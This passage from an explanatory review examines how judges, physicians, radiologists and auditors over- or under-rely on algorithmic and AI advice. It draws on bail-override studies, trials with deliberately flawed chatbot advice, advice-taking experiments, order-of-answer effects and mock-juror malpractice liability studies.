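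Researchers can't safely use the outcomes of released defendants to estimate what jailed defendants with the same score would have done if released. The judge may have jailed the more dangerous defendants because of something the score left out. The researchers want to find out whether judges have such knowledge and use it well.

Experiments on old X-rays or mammograms avoid the problem because the researchers know the correct answer for every case. A randomised trial in a working court avoids only part of it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believe is the first such trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. By randomly choosing which cases come with a score, researchers can measure how the score changes decisions, but they still can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if they had been free.

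### Bail judges who override risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age, criminal history and pending charges. The judges also saw information the algorithm did not use, including details of the charges and officers' notes about mental illness or threats to others.

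The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Some overrides reflect a different view of how much each kind of harm matters. A judge who thinks unnecessary detention is especially harmful will release more people than the algorithm recommends, even if she agrees with all its predictions. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) among those people with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 85% with the lowest predicted risk. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match its misconduct rate, however lenient she was.

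To estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. If one judge released everyone with a score below some cut-off, her cases would show how that whole group behaved, including people whom other judges would have jailed. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different cut-offs. A simpler method that didn't use the random assignment could show only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

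After accounting for the assignment, the researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% and 10% figures in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

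These are percentages of judges, not of overrides. A judge whose overrides do harm on balance may still make some good ones, which the method cannot identify.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

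Years of experience did not predict who did better, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The differences between judges were also fairly stable. After allowing for statistical noise, a judge's performance in the first half of her cases correlated at 0.64 with her performance in the second half.

The main assumption is that the judges were trying to prevent misconduct, as the law required. If they cared about something else, a higher misconduct rate would not prove they predicted badly. The researchers got similar results when they counted missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests alone, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike, so a concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the others' poor results.

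*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, treats the evidence about the better judges as suggestive because the study included only 62 judges. It also notes that judges elsewhere often override recommendations. In one experiment, judges followed them 70% of the time.

Overriding an algorithm can also add bias. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Racial disparities in release grew after the tool was introduced as part of a bail reform.

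### When professionals accept wrong advice

Professionals sometimes accept wrong AI advice, even after training that warns them about it. So trusting AI more is not enough, even if most bail judges would do better by following the algorithm.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial to measure this in physicians using ChatGPT. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

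*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference in diagnostic reasoning on the flawed cases would be about 28 points.

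Over-reliance doesn't account for all of the 14 points, however. A physician who rejected every error would still have lacked the correct suggestions that the other group received, and might have scored lower for that reason. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Evidence suggests that overruling the AI can be justified. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below its baseline. Long experience doesn't fully protect people from this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was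 wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be a poor product, so the experiment is better evidence of how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions than of how often those suggestions would harm patients.

### What happens when trust rises across the board

The same person can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others, and urging her to trust it more reduces under-reliance but worsens over-reliance. Suppose a physician and an AI each give a yes-or-no answer for 100 patients. Both are right about 70 patients and both are wrong about five. Only the AI is right about 15 and only the physician is right about 10, so alone she would score 80% and the AI 85%. The AI's advice can make a difference only in the 25 cases where they disagree. The table shows what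 happens if she accepts different shares of the AI's answers in those cases.

| Share of the AI's answers she accepts | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, whether right or wrong | 9 | 4 | 82 |
| 80%, whether right or wrong | 3 | 8 | 84 |
| 80% when right, 20% when wrong | 3 | 2 | 90 |

If she doubles her trust in the AI in every case, she avoids six mistakes but makes four new ones. Her accuracy rises by only two points, and the change does more harm than good if the new mistakes are over one and a half times as harmful as the ones she avoids. If she instead accepts the AI's answers selectively, as in the last row, she gets 90 patients right, more than she or the AI could alone.

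The same trade-off applies to the bail judges. A ban on overrides would have reduced overall misconduct in that city, since most judges used their discretion badly. It would also have prevented useful overrides by the 10% who did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on human oversight will suit every decision-maker.

To trust AI selectively, professionals need some signal of which outputs are reliable. Explanations don't reliably provide one, since they can also increase trust in wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more direct signal on 72 physicians trained in AI use. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability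 rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating averaged those of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The case ratings probably accounted for most of the gain, because physicians can't use a general accuracy figure to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, but the trial tested the two together. The ratings also help only when the other models detect the error, which may be easier with errors planted by researchers than with those a chatbot makes by itself.

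### Results across many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the review that Mishra and colleagues cited, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used 106 experiments to examine how often people and AI together do better than either alone. The review covers 370 comparisons published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

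People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

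The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's (−0.54), but when people were better alone, the combination did better than either (0.46). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than if they had always followed it. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

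Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the bail judges, most of whom predicted worse than the algorithm and overrode it badly, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not test this idea. Their average also combines two errors, rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. The experiments varied widely, and many participants were students or online workers, so the average is weak evidence about any one profession.

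*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review by the same researchers, covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Its experiments used generative AI, and almost none were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), so newer AI does not seem to have removed the problem. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

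Despite the shortfall, people still have something to add. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined the separate answers of physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups beat individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The physicians therefore had useful information that the models lacked, and a formula could use it without any physician having to decide when to overrule the AI.

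People might learn to judge better when to overrule the AI if they found out afterwards who had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and found that only 10 had given participants this feedback in any condition. Compared with the better of the person and the AI alone, the average result for the two together was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference is tentative. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain it. Many professionals don't get such feedback because of the selective labels problem. For example, a judge who jails a defendant against the algorithm's advice never learns whether she was right.

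## Overconfidence and anchoring on a first judgment

Professionals who seldom find out when they were wrong can easily overestimate how often they are right. An overconfident radiologist or auditor gives AI advice too little weight because she thinks she needs it less than she does. Anchoring can have the same effect even on professionals who aren't overconfident, because they revise their first judgment too little when new evidence arrives.

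The auditor in the earlier example expected loan losses of $10 million, while the AI estimated $20 million. Her typical error was $10 million and the AI's was $8 million, so the best weight on the AI's estimate was 0.61. If she thinks her typical error is only $5 million, the same formula gives 25 ÷ (25 + 64), or 0.28, and she settles on $12.8 million. A second auditor might know that her typical error is $10 million and still settle on $12.8 million, because she starts from her own figure and stops adjusting too soon. An observer who sees only their estimates can't tell which auditor is overconfident and which is anchored on her first figure.

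They should react differently, however, to a change in the order of the two estimates and to information about their own errors.

| Change | If the cause is overconfidence | If the cause is anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the AI's estimate before forming her own | Little difference, since she still trusts her own judgment more | Her final estimate ends up closer to the AI's |
| She learns how large her errors usually are | She gives the AI more weight | Little difference |

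Writing down an answer may itself make a person more confident in it, so overconfidence, as well as anchoring, could make it matter whether experts answer before or after seeing the AI's advice.

Overconfidence and anchoring should both reduce the weight experts give to any advice, whoever gives it, so they can't explain why auditors gave an AI's evidence less weight than the same evidence from a human specialist. The Danish physicians' behavior is even harder to explain this way. Either cause should have made them underweight a dipstick result too, but they gave it almost exactly the weight it deserved, even after stating their own estimates first.

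### Experiments on advice between people

Both explanations come from judge-advisor experiments, in which one person advises another. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to estimate the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again with their own estimate and another student's, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

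The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. The advisers were also students and about as accurate, so weighting both estimates equally, at 0.5, would have been sensible. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44.

This underweighting did little harm. The advice reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only a few per cent more. Underweighting does more harm when the adviser is much more accurate than the recipient, as an AI may be. If the adviser's typical error is half the recipient's and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.27 reduces the recipient's typical error by about 26%, while the best weight of 0.8 would reduce it by 55%.

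Other experiments have found similar weights. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the usual weight on advice at 0.30 to 0.35. Yaniv describes an experiment in which people combined their own forecasts with a statistical one and gave their own about twice the weight. Individual weights vary a lot within each experiment. In Yaniv's, 58% were about 0.3 or lower, but 22% were about 0.7 or higher, so students sometimes nearly adopted the advice outright.

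Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, named this habit egocentric discounting. The proposed explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for an adviser's, so their own seems better supported. A radiologist, for example, can point to the shadow that worried her, but an AI's figure of 80% may come with no reasons. Yaniv considers this explanation more likely than a reluctance to back down, because the students answered in private and nobody asked them to defend their first estimates.

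Some evidence doesn't fit this account well. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on egocentric discounting, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped people's own estimates with the advice. People then favoured the adviser's number, which they believed was their own. They couldn't have remembered reasons for an estimate they had never made, although they may have thought of some on the spot. Anchoring on a first judgment doesn't explain this result either, because the number they favoured wasn't their first judgment.

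Yaniv also found that students who knew more history gave advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33). Some of this difference was justified, since the more knowledgeable students had less to gain from advice. The groups' average errors are only a rough guide, but putting them into the formula used for the auditor gives best weights of about 0.47 and 0.64, roughly twice the weights the students used.

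The more knowledgeable students were also the most resistant to advice far from their own estimates. In a second experiment with 48 students, the more knowledgeable ones gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. The less knowledgeable students did not give distant advice less weight. Some suspicion is reasonable, since a very different estimate may well be a bad one. But if an expert treats strong disagreement as a sign that the AI is wrong, she will give its advice the least weight when she has made a serious mistake herself.

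### Professionals who discount all advice

Logg and colleagues tested working professionals rather than knowledgeable students. They compared 301 lay people with 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors. Both groups guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events, including Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 and Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answers.

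Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 0.30 typical of such experiments. They discounted the algorithm more than lay people did, but they also discounted human advice, so this was not algorithm aversion in the 2019 sense.

The researchers measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score. It is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities that the event happens and that it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gave Tesla a 60% chance of meeting the target, and the advice was 20%. Tesla narrowly missed the target, so her original forecast would score 0.72. If she gave the advice a weight of 0.1, she would move to 56% and score 0.63. With a weight of 0.5, she would move to 40% and score 0.32.

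Professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but professionals were less accurate than lay people when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues attribute this to how little the professionals used the advice with that label. But the result depends on only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions by the end of 2016 over a cyberattack or cyber espionage, and this happened on 29 December. With different events, the professionals might have lost more accuracy or none.

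The experiment doesn't prove that the professionals were overconfident, because a low weight of advice could have other causes. Three events are also too few to test anyone's calibration.

Logg and colleagues offer clearer evidence of overconfidence among lay people. Before estimating how a US state ranked in airline passengers, 403 participants chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. When the person was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was themselves. Participants also expected their own estimates to be more accurate than other participants', which can't be true on average when everyone has the same information. They had not yet made an estimate, so anchoring on one can't explain their confidence.

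People who prefer algorithms may still give them too little weight. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described one adviser as a randomly chosen person and the other as an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. The researchers put the best weights at 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm, so participants underweighted the algorithm much more than the person, even though they preferred it.

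### Who gains from AI help

If overconfidence makes people underuse AI, then among equally able people, those who judge their own ability accurately should gain more from AI. Experience and skill were poor predictors of which radiologists gained from using CheXpert.

Yu and colleagues used survey answers from 136 of these radiologists to predict how much each would gain from AI, based on whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest radiology, or had used AI tools before. With AI, the average error fell by 0.07 percentage points among radiologists with higher predicted gains and by 0.09 points among those with lower predicted gains, so the predictions failed to identify who would benefit more. When the researchers instead divided the radiologists by their actual gains, the better half improved by about 0.5 points and the other half got worse by about 0.4.

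Surprisingly, a radiologist's accuracy without AI was also a poor guide to how much she gained from using it. Less accurate radiologists should gain more from moving partway towards an independent source, even if they give it the same weight as their more accurate colleagues do. One possible reason for the poor prediction is that radiologists also misjudged what CheXpert's figures added to their own reading, so moving towards the AI often did not help. The radiologists who were most accurate without AI generally remained the most accurate with it.

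Self-knowledge appears to be a better predictor. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), 732 people looked at photographs of 160 faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Some also received an AI's estimate for some of the photographs. They knew that the AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best. To use it well, they had to know roughly how accurate they were themselves, because poor judges of age should have largely deferred to the AI, while the very best should have relied mainly on their own judgment.

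*The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* found that AI helped people with low ability more. Among people of equal ability, those with accurate beliefs about that ability gained more. People who knew they were bad at the task gained the most. The journal version calculates that if everyone's beliefs were accurate, the AI would reduce differences in performance by nearly twice as much.

This pattern supports overconfidence as a cause, because if people revised too little regardless of how accurate they thought they were, knowing their own accuracy would not help them. But the researchers only measured people's self-knowledge and did not change it. People who judge their own accuracy well may also be better at using probabilities in general, which would help them use an AI's. A stronger test would be to tell a random half of the participants their own error rates and see whether they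 then used the AI better than the rest.

The participants were also lay people. Martin found a similar link between self-knowledge and gains among the CheXpert radiologists, which makes it more likely that the pattern extends to professionals. But that evidence has the same weakness, because nobody randomly assigned the radiologists' self-knowledge.

### When the professional answers first

To test anchoring, researchers can vary whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) did this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional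 answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

Those eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. Their final answers agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw the AI from the start.

The published percentages also give a rough estimate of how often each group rightly and wrongly overruled the AI. The AI matched the correct answer, defined as the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, on 94% of findings. The radiologists matched it on 91% if they saw the AI's output from the start and 90% if they answered first. Each answer is a yes or a no, so when a radiologist and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The table gives right and wrong overrulings as shares of all findings. Small differences between the columns are uncertain because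 the shares come from rounded figures.

| | Saw the AI from the start | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled the AI when it was right | 6% | 7.5% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 3% | 3.5% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 3% | 2.5% |

Radiologists who gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice rejected more correct advice, which is consistent with anchoring. But those who saw the advice from the start rejected nearly as much of it when it was correct, and in both groups the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Anchoring on a first answer can therefore explain only a small part of these radiologists' rejections of correct advice.

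The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start seem to have relied heavily on the red triangle. They reported 48% of the findings that the AI scored between 60% and 65%, which had a triangle, but only 20% of those it scored between 55% and 59%, which did not. The group that answered first reported 40% and 25%. Fogliato and colleagues call this anchoring too, with the AI's output as the anchor. It was strongest for less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%).

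Seeing the AI's advice first makes radiologists less accurate when the AI is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues measured this on findings where radiologists usually agree, because the correct answer is most reliable there. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% among radiologists who saw its advice from the start and 66% among those who answered first. When it was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. If these rates held elsewhere, showing the advice first would increase overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. It might still be worse if the extra errors were especially dangerous.

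With only 19 participants, none of these differences in accuracy is firm. The radiologists may also have revised little for reasons other than anchoring. A radiologist who has just finished with 33 findings may not want to reopen them, even if she is willing to believe the AI. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray, so those who answered before seeing the AI's advice could not have spent much extra time reconsidering. When radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had seen its advice from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion, which suggests that they took the disagreement more seriously.

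Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier experiments with lay people that had mixed results. In one, answering before seeing the AI's advice made people less reliant on wrong advice. In another, it slightly improved their predictions, and a third found no difference. In the CheXpert experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that answering first affected accuracy.

The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues revised their judgments much more readily than the veterinary radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders, so that 27 clinicians saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own and 43 answered first. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12, with an average gain of 14.9 percentage points. Making a first judgment did not stop these physicians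 from using GPT-4's advice, although they may still have used it too little.

Overall scores were 3 points higher when GPT-4's answer came first, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps alone were 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This looks like evidence of anchoring, since physicians who had not yet committed to an answer did better.

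The two groups received different advice, however. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and GPT-4 then often repeated their diagnoses. They may have done worse because GPT-4 had less to add, rather than because they clung to their first answers. The trial can't separate these explanations. It also included no planted errors, so it can't show how many more mistakes physicians would accept from GPT-4 if they read its analysis first.

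The kidney specialists who kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing GPT-5's correct one had also answered first. GPT-5's suggestions were prepared beforehand, so the specialists' answers could not have influenced them. But no group saw the suggestions before answering, so the trial can't show how much of this resistance came from answering first.

Models other than GPT-4 also tend to follow a physician's opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) simulated the exchange with case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. A clinician's diagnosis or plan could change a model's recommendations for better or worse. A hospital could prevent this influence by having the AI analyse each case before it receives the physician's opinion. The physician could still write down her own diagnosis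 before reading the AI's.

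## Accountability and legal liability

A professional can correctly conclude that the AI is probably right and still overrule it because she will have to answer for the decision if it goes wrong. This differs from overconfidence and anchoring, which distort her judgment of the evidence.

### The argument from blame

Fear of blame may lead professionals to give AI advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The professional who signs a scan report or an audit opinion is responsible for the decision, whatever the AI recommended. If she expects more blame for an error she makes by following a machine than for one she makes by relying on her own judgment, she may discount the machine's advice to protect herself.

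An expert's responsibility for a decision is mostly a matter of law. When an AI suggests a diagnosis and a radiologist confirms or rejects it, most legal experts hold the radiologist responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. But it is an empirical question which errors she expects to be blamed for, whether that expectation changes how she uses the AI, and whether she is right about how others would judge her. Expecting blame could lead her to underweight the AI's advice even if she is wrong about how others would judge her, but hospitals and audit firms could then reduce underweighting by correcting her mistake.

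Fear of blame can make professionals underweight AI advice or over-rely on it, depending on which error brings more blame. Suppose a professional and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will follow the AI only when she thinks its chance of being right is above a certain threshold. That threshold is set in the same way as the threshold for treating a patient, with blame in place of harm. If wrongly following the AI brings twice as much blame as wrongly overruling it, the threshold is 67%, and she will overrule an AI that she thinks is 60% likely to be right. If wrongly overruling it brings twice as much blame, the threshold is 33%, and she will follow an AI that she thinks is only 40% likely to be right.

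### Physicians who accept or reject AI advice

American juries usually decide whether a physician was negligent, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, analysed answers from 1,356 American adults surveyed in March 2020. In their case, a woman with ovarian cancer was treated at a hospital that routinely used an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose.

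The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the AI was wrong when the physician accepted its advice and right when he rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The physicians' ratings matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The table gives the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

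| Who judged the physician | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI recommended the other | Higher dose, AI recommended it | Higher dose, AI recommended the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

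Participants' ratings were higher in every comparison when the AI had recommended the dose, which suggests that they did not blame physicians for trusting a machine. In the 2020 study, the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose rather than the higher one raised it by only 0.68. Participants also thought it slightly more reasonable to accept the AI's nonstandard dose (5.09) than to reject it and give the standard one (4.55), although legal scholars had warned that physicians who followed unusual AI advice would increase their risk of liability, because malpractice law favours standard care.

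The effect was much smaller among American adults in 2023, when the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Tacconelli and colleagues consider this a successful replication because the pattern was the same, but an effect a third of the original size gives physicians a much weaker legal reason to follow the AI. The two studies worded the question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes. Among German adults, the AI's support made almost no difference when the patient got the higher dose.

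German physicians were more lenient than either group of lay people, but they also rated a colleague lower for rejecting the AI's recommendation of the standard dose (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03). When the AI recommended the higher dose, neither the physicians nor the lay people in the 2023 samples clearly preferred accepting or rejecting it.

These results come from one short written case, without the opposing experts and deliberation of a real trial. The AI was an approved system that the hospital used routinely, and jurors might be harsher on a physician who followed a general-purpose chatbot. Neither study included a physician who worked without AI, so they can't show whether an error made by following AI brings more blame than one made without it.

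The ratings also cover only what happens after a patient is harmed. A physician's total legal risk also depends on how often her decisions cause harm. If the AI is more accurate than she is, following it should reduce the number of patients who have a reason to sue.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI flagged

In a study in the journal NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two invented lawsuits against radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality,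 and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

In the brain-bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient against the radiologist was:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |

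When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had also missed, they received no more blame than one who worked alone, but a radiologist who overruled a correct AI received considerably more. This contradicts the claim that following a machine is the riskier choice, at least for this kind of mistake.

The error rate in the last row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI makes no mistakes, and that telling them otherwise makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. But the 33% figure is for a radiologist who agreed with the AI.

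In a later experiment by the same group, participants blamed a radiologist less often if she had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the judgments of 282 participants on a similar brain-bleed case, in both versions of which the AI flagged the scan correctly. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When she read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 did (52.9%). According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the lower figure is close to what the researchers had found for a radiologist who did not use AI.

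The experiment can't show whether the benefit came from an independent first reading or from looking twice. But radiologists who want legal protection now have some reason to record an answer before consulting the AI. The veterinary radiologists who worked in that order rejected slightly more correct advice than those who saw the AI's output from the start, so a hospital that adopted this order to reduce blame might also make its radiologists slightly more likely to underweight correct advice.

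Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks fear of blame discourages radiologists from overruling AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high" and that patients suffer unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. His concern is over-reliance on AI, and the experiments measured jurors' opinions rather than what radiologists do. Jurors also see only the overrulings that end badly, so radiologists get no credit in court for the false alarms they correctly dismiss.

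These cases involve missed findings, which suggests that fear of liability could lead a radiologist to overweight the AI's positive results and underweight its negative ones. An extra test seldom leads to a lawsuit, but a missed bleed may. The Danish physicians did underweight the AI's negative results, but none of them mentioned liability, and they responded correctly to negative dipstick results, which should have raised the same fear.

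### What professionals expect

The argument depends on how professionals expect jurors to judge them, which may not be how jurors would. In surveys and interviews, some professionals say they fear overruling the AI, whereas the argument requires that they fear following it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and used an AI program to detect bleeding in the brain. About a third (21 of 65) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the program. Almost as many said its frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions.

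*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were similarly wary of disagreeing with chest X-ray software when their hospitals first introduced it, but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they knew the patient's history and had earlier images, while the software analysed only one X-ray.

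Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about both following and overruling AI advice in psychiatry. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." Physicians also worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation, for example when a tool flags a patient as suicidal and the psychiatrist disagrees after talking to the patient.

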